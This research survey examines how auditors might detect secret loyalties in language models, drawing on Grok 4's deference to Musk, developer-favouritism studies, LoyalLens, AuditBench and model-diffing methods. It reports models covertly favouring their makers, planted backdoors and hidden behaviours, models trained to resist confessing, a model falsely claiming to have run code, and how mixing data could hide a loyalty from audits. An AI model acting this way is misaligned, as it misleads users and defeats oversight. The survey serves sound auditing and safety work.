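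Interventions provide stronger evidence. If a researcher replaces the model's representation of Warren with its representation of Tammy Baldwin, the answer about the senator's birthplace should change from Oklahoma to Wisconsin, and the answer about her law school from Rutgers to the University of Wisconsin. A direction that only makes the model say "Baldwin" would produce neither change. This swap should also work in earlier layers than swapping the answers.

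A task can also require the model to avoid the name. The Anthropic researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without stating it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They kept 63 items on which the model did both reliably, then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept (here, "France").

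Removing the France vector in late layers, 75–92% of the way through the model, made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as one would expect of a vector that prepares the next word. Removing it in earlier layers, at 38–54%, had little effect when the model was supposed to name France, but made the model name France about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the word. Removing the vector for a different concept of the same type had a significantly smaller effect. In those earlier layers, the model evidently used its representation of France to avoid saying the word.

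The same test would also work for an actor. After a description of Warren, the researcher could ask the model to name a senator who does not fit it. If removing "Warren" in the earlier layers makes the model answer "Warren" by mistake, while removing "Klobuchar" does not, the model was using Warren's identity while planning to say someone else's name.

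## Testing whether the actor's interests change the model's decisions

A model can use Elizabeth Warren's identity to name her home state or law school without favouring her. But if a newspaper editor asks whether to publish a story about an expenses error in Warren's office, and the model recommends holding the story because it would hurt her, the model is treating her interests as a reason for its decision. To detect this, researchers need to test decisions in which she has something to gain or lose, and compare them with the same decisions about similar senators.

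### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The accompanying research agenda also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. A loyalty could be narrow, such as inserting one particular security flaw whenever a password appears, or broad, with the model looking for chances to help the principal in every conversation and deciding for itself how to do so.

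The agenda's interpretability work aims to test whether the actor's interests affect what the model does more than the interests of comparable actors, which serve as controls.

The agenda gives two reasons to doubt that researchers can find loyalty to an actor by looking inside a model. First, loyalty is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge of the actor. Even a neutral model has to work out who would benefit from a story about Warren to advise the editor well, so its activations may track her interests as closely as a loyal model's would. Second, a model with a narrow loyalty, such as a fixed response to a password, may never represent the principal's interests at all, so an auditor could find nothing unusual and wrongly clear it.

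### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Within days, The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the model sometimes searched online for Musk's stance on an issue before giving an opinion. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes an answer about the New York mayoral election. Grok noted that Musk's recent posts did not mention the election, then commented that a proposal by the candidate Zohran Mamdani to raise the minimum wage to $30 "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, Grok did not cite Musk. When AFP asked whether its programming included instructions to consult him, Grok denied it.

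The software developer Simon Willison (2025) suggested that the model had an odd sense of identity, which led it to look for earlier opinions from itself or its owner when asked for its own. He thought xAI probably hadn't intended this. In a July 15 statement that Willison quotes, xAI gave a similar explanation. It said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but identified xAI as its maker and searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

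By then, xAI had already changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that the new version included an instruction that Grok should not base its preferences on its developers' public statements. xAI also said it was working on a fix to the model itself, which suggests it did not think the prompt was the whole problem.

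Grok's searches fit at least three explanations, so they can't show what the model represented. The model may have given weight to Musk's interests. It may have treated his views as evidence of what its own views were supposed to be, as xAI's account implies. Or it may have learned to look up its developer whenever a question contained "you".

Other tests could distinguish these explanations. If researchers told the model that a different company had made it, and it then searched for the head of that company, that would suggest Musk matters only as the owner of the company it thinks made it. Researchers could also ask the model which electric car to buy. Musk has a stake in the answer, but the question doesn't ask for the model's views on a topic where he has an official position. A model loyal to him should lean towards Tesla, while xAI's explanation gives no reason to expect this.

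Grok 4 also may not meet the definition of a secret loyalty, because AFP could read the references to Musk in its answers and, if xAI's account is right, nobody caused the behaviour on purpose.

### Models and the companies that made them

There is more systematic evidence on whether models favour their own developers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. Other models scored how favourable each answer was to the company. Finke and Casper then fitted

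score = average + model + story + judge + template + θχ + error,

where χ is ½ if the story is about the company that made the model and −½ if it is not. The other terms allow for models that are positive about everyone, stories that are less damaging than others, and so on. This leaves θ as the extra favour that a company's models show towards that company. A company whose scandals happened to be minor would not get a high θ, because its stories would look minor to the other companies' models too.

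θ would be 1 if a company's models were as favourable as possible to that company and as unfavourable as possible to its rivals. The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic, 0.036 for OpenAI, and close to zero for Alibaba, Meta and Google. At each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. Newer models may really be less partial, or they may be better at detecting tests.

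Finke and Casper consider three explanations: the company wanted this behaviour, the company caused it by accident (for example, by training on its employees' internal writing), or the model developed a goal of protecting its developer. They acknowledge that their results don't show which is correct. Part of the effect may not involve the company's interests. At least 23 answers from two Claude models expressed suspicion that a story from after their training cutoff was a fake written to test them. However, adjusting for the models' training cutoffs hardly changed the estimates.

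*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that differ only in which company they name. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favourable when the company was Google.

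A model might reasonably take the investor's question to be partly about the named company. The researchers therefore used a second prompt, which asks whether any company will reach human-level AI with language models. In this prompt, the user quotes a tweet, and the company appears only as a tag in that tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to AI when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and their summarised reasoning mostly did not disclose the influence.

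No single answer shows whether the company's name changed it. Betley and colleagues instead estimate the share of answers that must have been biased:

b = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

where p₁ is the share of answers that favour the company when the prompt names it, and p₀ is the share that would count as favourable anyway. If the shares were 70% and 50%, for instance, b would be 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. This assumes that a biased answer always comes out favourable.

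The same researchers also had coding agents grade answers labelled with the names of different models, although one model had written them all. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled as GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

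Most of these results could come from positive associations. A model that has read many flattering things about its developer may describe it warmly whether or not the developer has anything at stake. The most informative experiment in *Value Leakage* therefore keeps the company the same and changes which choice benefits it. A user is choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. In some prompts the user works at the model's developer, and in others the developer is making the offer. All the Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

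Both prompts mention Anthropic, so general warmth towards the company doesn't obviously explain this. The model's advice could still reflect a belief that Anthropic is an unusually good place to work. The advice about the research would then be poor, but the model would not necessarily be serving the company.

The form of the question also affects whether a bias shows up. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. The models argued strongly for whichever side they were assigned, with almost no trace of their own position, but when users asked for advice, they covertly steered it towards their own opinions. An auditor who only asked a model to write for and against a senator could therefore miss a bias that appears when someone asks it for a recommendation.

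### Varying the actor's stake

A researcher can use the story about Warren's expenses to build a test for a particular actor. The researcher writes two versions of the editor's question, one with the senator's next election four years away and one with it in two days, when the story could do much more damage. Everything else stays the same, including the evidence for the story. The researcher then repeats both versions with Amy Klobuchar, Tammy Baldwin and the other matched senators.

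The model's leaning can be written as

Y = log [P(hold) / P(publish)],

so 0 means that the two recommendations are equally likely and a positive number means that the model leans towards holding the story. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Election in four years | Election in two days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Average of the matched senators | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

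An editor has good reason to be more careful just before an election, so the model can legitimately change its advice. What matters is whether the change is larger for Warren:

D = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

The closer election raises the odds of "hold" about 2.2 times as much for Warren as for the others. When little is at stake, the model treats her almost the same as the others (0.3 against 0.2), so a researcher who used only the low-stakes version would have found almost no difference.

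A few precautions make the result easier to interpret:

- The answer that helps the senator should sometimes be "hold" and sometimes "publish". Otherwise, a model that is simply more cautious about Warren would look loyal to her. A flattering story that needs another week of checking would work.
- The decision should be close. If the model is certain to recommend publishing, a modest preference for Warren won't show in its answers.
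- The researcher should ask the model separately who benefits from each option. A model that doesn't understand the stake can't act on it.
- The stake should take several forms, such as votes, money and reputation. An effect that appears in only one type of story may be about that type of story.

Even a large D could come from the model's knowledge about Warren. If the model associates her with campaigns against financial misconduct, it may rate an expenses story about her as more newsworthy or more likely to be a smear, and the closer election could amplify that judgement. Several controls with similar reputations would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

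### Changing what the model represents

Next, the researcher keeps the text of the prompt about Warren but replaces the model's internal representation of her with its representation of Baldwin. If Warren's identity causes the extra 0.8, D should fall to about zero. Patching Warren's representation into the prompt about Baldwin should create a similar effect there. As before, swaps between other senators show how much the procedure disturbs the model's advice in general.

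This would show that the model uses Warren's identity in the decision, but the swap replaces everything the model associates with her, including both any tendency to help her and any information about her record. To separate the two, the researcher needs a representation of how much the model favours an option, distinct from its information about that option.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and used the choices to score how much each model preferred each task. They trained a ridge regression probe to predict these scores from activations at the end of the task's description. On new tasks, the correlation between predictions and scores was 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen.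 On topics left out of training, it was 0.834 and 0.872.

To test whether the probe detects preferences or only the kinds of task the model tends to like, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and told Gemma to play an evil character. Under the model's normal persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of a text, scored harmful tasks lower under both personas, by 3.23 points under the normal one and 1.01 under the evil one. The direction in Gemma therefore seems to follow what the current character prefers.

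Steering strongly affected Gemma's choice between two tasks. The researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. As the steering strength rose from −6% to +6% of the usual size of the activations, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. In Qwen, steering along the probe's direction had no comparable effect with any method they tried, even though the probe was more accurate there.

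None of these tasks involved an actor's interests, but the method could be adapted to the editor's question. A researcher would read the preference score for "hold" and "publish" in each version of the prompt. If the model has a preference for protecting Warren, a higher stake should raise the score for "hold" more for her than for the other senators. The researcher could then remove that extra amount along the preference direction and see whether D disappears. If it does, and the model still answers factual questions about Warren correctly, that would be good evidence that the extra caution came from a preference. If D stays the same, the cause may be a belief about her or a preference that the direction doesn't capture. The second is a real possibility because Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences.

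Their results on personas also suggest testing the model in more than one persona. A probe trained on the normal assistant only partly predicted other characters' preferences, and a loyalty might appear only when the model is playing a particular role.

### Do political directions affect decisions?

An intervention that changes how a model describes politics may have little effect on its choices between politicians. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered three models along directions from ideology probes trained on American lawmakers and tested them on three new tasks.

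In the first task, the models judged whether 240 political statements were liberal or conservative. Zhang steered between 8 and 96 attention heads at a time and measured the correlation between the strength of steering and the average label:

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
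| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

A negative correlation means steering the model to the left made it call more statements conservative. The paper's description of how it numbered the labels implies the opposite sign, but its caption and discussion both support this reading. Llama-2 behaved as though its own position had moved left, making everything else seem further right. Llama-3.1 mostly did the reverse. Each correlation comes from only seven steering strengths and measures how regular the effect was, not how large.

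In the second task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the statements neutrally. Steering shifted the rewritten text to the left or right as expected, but strong steering to the right also made some of it incoherent.

The third task asked whom a liberal or a conservative would vote for, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The effects were weak or opposite to what was expected. The liberal voter chose Biden almost regardless of the steering. For the conservative voter, Llama-3.1's answers shifted in the expected direction and Qwen's barely changed. In Llama-2, steering to the right made a vote for Biden more likely.

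In a later thesis with the same title, Zhang (2026) suggests that the vote may depend on other representations, such as how positively the model represents each candidate. The words "as a conservative" may instead fix the answer so firmly that steering can't change it. Training the models to be agreeable and inoffensive may also have pushed them towards Biden. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

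The first of them matters most for work on specific actors. If a model's choice between Biden and Trump depends on what it represents about the two men, a general left–right direction is the wrong thing to change, and finding no effect is weak evidence of whether the model favours either of them. The second is a reason to avoid prompts that largely dictate the answer. "As a liberal, would you vote for Biden or Trump?" leaves the model much less room to show a preference than the editor's question does.

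### A model with a known loyalty

Researchers can't be sure which actors, if any, an ordinary model favours. One solution is to deliberately train a model to be loyal to an actor, then check whether a method detects the loyalty. *LoyalLens*, a small hackathon project by 2vane from July 2026, did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and fictional actors. The original model knew nothing about these actors, so telling loyalty from ordinary knowledge was much easier than it would be for a real company or politician.

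Each loyal model had a control trained on the same prompts and decisions. Their training data differed only in about 120 answer tokens, which favoured the principal for the loyal model and were neutral for the control. A linear probe on the activations distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that did not mention the principal.

The project itself raises the obvious objection that any two fine-tuned models may be separable. Further training changes a model's weights, which probably shifts its activations slightly on almost any text. A linear probe can detect a small shift if it is consistent. The project replies that the two training sets differ only in the 120 tokens, so nothing else can cause the separation.

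The reply rules out a difference in topic or vocabulary elsewhere in the data, but it shows only that the 120 tokens caused the shift, not that the shift represents loyalty. A model trained with 120 different tokens about the best pizza topping might be just as easy to separate from its control. The success on unrelated prompts is consistent with this concern, since a loyal model has no need to represent its principal while answering a question about something else.

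The direction also failed to transfer between principals, so 2vane claims to detect loyalty to a particular principal rather than loyalty in general. But the transfer would also fail if each direction only reflected the training run that produced it. Two comparisons would help distinguish these explanations. One is to train a second model to be loyal to the same principal from a different random start, then apply the first model's probe to it. The other is to apply the probe to pairs of models that differ in 120 tokens unrelated to any actor. If the probe worked on the second loyal model but did not flag the unrelated pairs, there would be much stronger evidence that the models represent loyalty.

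An auditor would struggle to use this method in practice because it requires a model that is otherwise identical to the suspect model but has no secret loyalty. The developer of a secretly loyal model is unlikely to supply one.

### Liking an actor or acting on its stake

The other part of *LoyalLens* is closer to the question of whether the principal's interests are a reason. It gives the model decisions with two options and fits

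y = α + βm + γc,

where y measures how much more likely the model is to choose the option that favours the principal. The project calls α valence, meaning how much the model likes the principal, and β the extent to which the principal is a reason to act. It compares both with their values in the control model.

The project's README does not define m or c. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that m is how much the principal gains from the favourable option and c is how much the user loses. In all three models, γ is −0.8 and c is 1.

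| Model | α | β | y when the principal gains 1 | y when the principal gains 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Likes the principal | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Acts on the principal's stake | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

The model that has a fixed preference for the principal favours it by 1.5 more than the control does, whether the principal's gain is small or large. The model that acts on the stake differs from the control by only 0.5 when the gain is small and by 2.5 when it is large. An audit that used only small stakes would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order. On these definitions, the third model would accept a loss to the user of 0.75 for each unit the principal gains (0.6 / 0.8). This ratio may be why the project calls the method the Principal Exchange Rate.

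2vane summarises the result as "valence-not-reason", meaning that the loyal models favoured the principal, but not because more was at stake for it. The same result appeared in a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B. The probe's AUROC of 1.00 is therefore not evidence of stake-sensitive loyalty, since the probe separated the models perfectly without it.

The result may be due more to the training than to the method. About 120 changed tokens could easily teach a small model to pick the option containing a certain name, which it can do without representing anyone's interests. Such a model would have one of the narrow loyalties that, according to the research agenda, are likely to leave little trace. It could still do harm, because it would favour the principal in important decisions as well as trivial ones. To test whether the method can detect a loyalty that responds to stakes, someone would have to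 train a model on decisions where the right answer for the principal depends on how much it stands to gain, then check whether β rises.

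## Finding a favoured actor when nobody knows which one to look for

All the tests so far require the auditor to have an actor in mind. A probe for Elizabeth Warren needs passages about her, and the editor's question needs a senator whose interests are at stake. An auditor who receives a finished model may not know whom it favours, if anyone. Asking the model is unlikely to help. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning models with a planted loyalty revealed nothing until the auditors knew whom the models were loyal to, and detection stayed low even then. The Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples, but the auditor would first have to find a prompt in which the favoured actor comes up.

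The main alternative is to compare the suspect model with another model. If someone trained a loyalty into the model, an earlier version should lack it.

### Subtracting the original model's activations

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts, and it is a common way to add a new behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method for finding out what a model was fine-tuned on, called the Activation Difference Lens:

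1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of web text, which need have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activation in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, then average over the samples: δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original).
3. Translate each of the five averages into words. The logit lens can do this, but a method called Patchscope worked better. It gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, inserts a scaled version of δ at the last token, and records which word the model produces next.
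4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding αδ at every token while it answers ordinary requests. The strength α is the highest at which the text still makes sense.

Averaging over unrelated texts removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning adds regardless of the input. One of the test models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope translated its shift into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response featured a cat-themed coffee.

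The 33 test models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one was the cat lover. The researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send prompts to both versions of the model. Another model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning on a scale of 1 to 5.

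| What the agent had | Broad objective right (grade 2 or more) | Specific details right (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No lens results, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens made the agent more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective. Minder and colleagues report that the agent was over 30 times better on details with the lens. That ratio is so large mainly because the agent almost never got the details right without it.

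The main limit is that the signal depends on uniform training data. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by expecting cakes everywhere. When the researchers removed the shift, the models became worse at predicting their training texts and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary ones. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the signal. One ordinary text for every ten about the false facts weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. In two of the three models, the false facts survived the mixing fairly well. Someone who wanted to hide a loyalty could therefore mix in ordinary text and probably keep much of the effect.

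The results are also only indirect evidence about actors. None of the 33 models had learned to favour a person, company or state; the closest had learned to express a love of cats. A loyalty that affects only policy advice about one senator might barely change how a model processes random web text. Because the method returns single tokens, many names would appear only as fragments.

### Comparing the outputs

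Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits instead of their activations. For each possible next token v after a text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = logit_tuned(v, x) − logit_original(v, x).

They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then count how often each token appears in these lists. A token can score highly even if the model would almost never write it.

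In models trained on false facts about cake baking, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested ratio of ordinary texts to cake texts, up to two to one. The agent also got better grades with Diff Mining. This comparison used only one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, but Diff Mining also did fairly well in a harder test on Llama 3.3 70B. That model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models (which score answers during training) prefer, and had then been trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them.

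The choice of text matters. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the researchers used multilingual text, so an auditor worried about political loyalties should probably include political news, preferably from several countries.

The same multilingual run shows that the method could easily suggest the wrong actor. All the planted beliefs were about reward models, but the run's list of tokens included "France" and "French", which an auditor might take for signs of loyalty to France. The words may have come from a planted belief about quoting the population of any country an answer mentions.

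### How often auditing agents succeed

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours to compare auditing tools. The 14 behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two using documents that describe it and two using conversations that demonstrate it. One model in each pair then received a stronger form of training against confessing.

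An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Black-box tools work only with a model's inputs and outputs. The agent could write the start of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a plain text. None of these helped when the agent had to operate them itself (34.5–35.0%). They helped a lot when a second model produced many varied inputs for the agent:

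| Tool, with a second model writing the inputs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message | 53.2% |
| Continuing a plain text | 58.0% |

The white-box tools, which read or change activations, included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, steering, and a model trained to describe activations in words. In document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In the corresponding conversation-trained models they made almost no difference (33.5% to 34.4%), and with the stronger training they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty reduced success overall, to 22.3%, because it often produced confessions to problems the models didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads.

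The loyalty to Russia seems to be one of the harder behaviours to find. In a post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out. They also used some of the loyalty models while developing the tools, so any success on those models may slightly overstate how well the tools work.

Some models had another planted behaviour: they gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through conversation, and no white-box tool helped. But when the models had to write the user's messages themselves, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the relevant actor without anyone supplying a name. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or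 15 of 16 attempts in the versions with the weaker training.

Useful evidence did not always lead to the right guess. In models trained to cheat on impossible coding problems, the sparse autoencoder returned features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The success rates also don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 models have one and the agent gets ten guesses.

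*AuditBench* did not include the Activation Difference Lens among the agent's tools. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used the benchmark to test two newer methods of comparing models. The first isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It did much better than earlier methods on document-trained models but was close to the baseline on conversation-trained ones. The second amplifies the differences in logits and performed about as well as the first. It can also use a reference model with a safety prompt in place of the original model.

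### When there is no original model

A developer may release only the finished model, without the original it was trained from. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, replaces the original with a different public model, called the anchor. Two unrelated models have different activations on almost any text, so the researchers first fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches the anchor how the suspect model normally works, but not what the suspect model does in rare situations that the prompts don't cover.

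They then run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart the activations are. One version of the score is

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_anchor, h_suspect)],

where the sum runs over the layers and cos is the cosine similarity of the two activations at the end of prompt x. The prompts come in 518 groups of ten, each on one subject, and the score for a group is

z = (average s in the group − average s on ordinary prompts) / σ,

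where σ is the standard deviation of s on ordinary prompts. A z of 1.645 marks roughly the top 5%.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger the quotes but still had a z of about 6. This helps auditors, who are much more likely to include the right subject than the exact trigger. The method also ranked the relevant groups well above chance in seven other models with hidden triggers.

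The evidence on real political behaviour is weaker. Prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China had a z of 5.0 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.85 in DeepSeek-7B, well short of the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues also point out that we can't tell from such a difference whether anyone intended it. Independently trained models differ in what they refuse to discuss, so we should expect some divergence on sensitive subjects.

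The auditor could give each politician, company or state its own group of prompts, then rank these actors by how unusually the suspect processes text about them. The ranking would not show whether the suspect favours an actor, dislikes it, or has merely learned more about it than the anchor has. The method would also miss a model that favours an actor in everyday conversations, because the anchor would learn to copy that favouritism. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger ones.

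*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares unrelated models in another way, using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. A crosscoder can find features that only one of the models has. Without labels, this method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the clearest examples so far of such a comparison finding political actors in models that nobody had altered for the test.

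The researchers checked that the first feature did not represent propaganda in general by amplifying it on controversial questions about other countries. Each time, the model began to talk about the Communist Party. This is good evidence of what the feature represents, but it does not show that the party's interests carry special weight in the model's decisions. Anthropic describes the tool as a screen, since one comparison can produce thousands of features and only a small fraction may matter.

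### From a name to a hypothesis

Suppose one of these methods returns "Warren", "senator" and "bankruptcy". The model may favour Elizabeth Warren, but fine-tuning on Senate news could produce the same words, as could training the model to criticise her or to avoid mentioning her. Kocher and colleagues found "photos" and "selfies" in a model that had learned never to say its secret word, "smile".

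The auditor therefore has to turn the name into a specific claim, such as "the model is more likely to recommend holding a damaging story about Warren when an election is near", and write it down before testing it. The test needs fresh prompts, because any conversations that made the auditor suspect Warren, by seeming to show the model protecting her, will support the hypothesis even if the pattern arose by chance.

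The editor's question then works as before, with Amy Klobuchar, Tammy Baldwin and other matched senators as controls. The original model, if available, is a second control. Suppose raising the stakes increases the fine-tuned model's leaning towards "hold" by 0.8 more for Warren than for the other senators. If the difference is 0.7 in the original model, fine-tuning added only 0.1. Both models learned about Warren from the same earlier training, so comparing them removes much of the effect of ordinary knowledge about her, which matched senators alone can't do.

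A further test doesn't require the auditor to guess the situation in which a loyalty appears. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change, usually 3–25%. A model that already has the behaviour, even in a narrow context, should pick it up more easily. They measure

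R = e(limited) / e(full),

where e is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with limited or with all trainable weights. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two that an extensive search had not found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

The method also separated seven of the *AuditBench* models from an ordinary Qwen3-14B, though the behaviours tested did not include the loyalty. For Warren, the auditor could write a set of examples in which the assistant openly protects her, and otherwise identical sets for Klobuchar and Baldwin. If the suspect model learns to protect Warren much more easily than the others, that supports the hypothesis. The auditor should repeat the procedure on an ordinary model, since models may learn any behaviour more easily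 when it involves a famous person.

### False alarms from a long list

Sometimes there is no lead at all, and the auditor has to test a long list of actors. Suppose that the list has 200 names and the model favours exactly one of them. The test catches a favoured actor 80% of the time and wrongly flags any other actor 5% of the time. The expected number of false alarms is

199 × 0.05 ≈ 10,

against 0.8 correct ones, so only about 7% of the alarms are right. If the model favoured nobody, the auditor would still expect ten names. Testing each actor with four kinds of stake and reporting any that stood out would make this worse, because it would mean 800 tests and about 40 false alarms.

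The usual correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025%. This nearly eliminates false alarms but also makes a real loyalty hard to detect. The alternative is to keep the 5% threshold for a first round, then retest only the flagged actors with fresh prompts. The table compares these options, assuming that random errors in the scores follow a normal distribution. In the second round, each of the roughly 11 flagged actors gets four times as many prompts, and the threshold is 5% divided by 11.

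| Procedure | Chance of catching the favoured actor | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One round, 5% threshold | 80% | 10 |
| One round, 0.025% threshold | 16% | 0.05 |
| Two rounds | 79% | 0.05 |

The second round adds only about 22% to the number of prompts, because it covers so few actors. It works because an actor flagged by chance in the first round is unlikely to be flagged again.

This calculation accounts only for chance. Some of the 200 actors will differ from their controls for ordinary reasons, such as a recent scandal that makes the model more cautious about them. The second round won't filter out these actors, because its extra prompts make such differences easier to detect, but more closely matched controls might.
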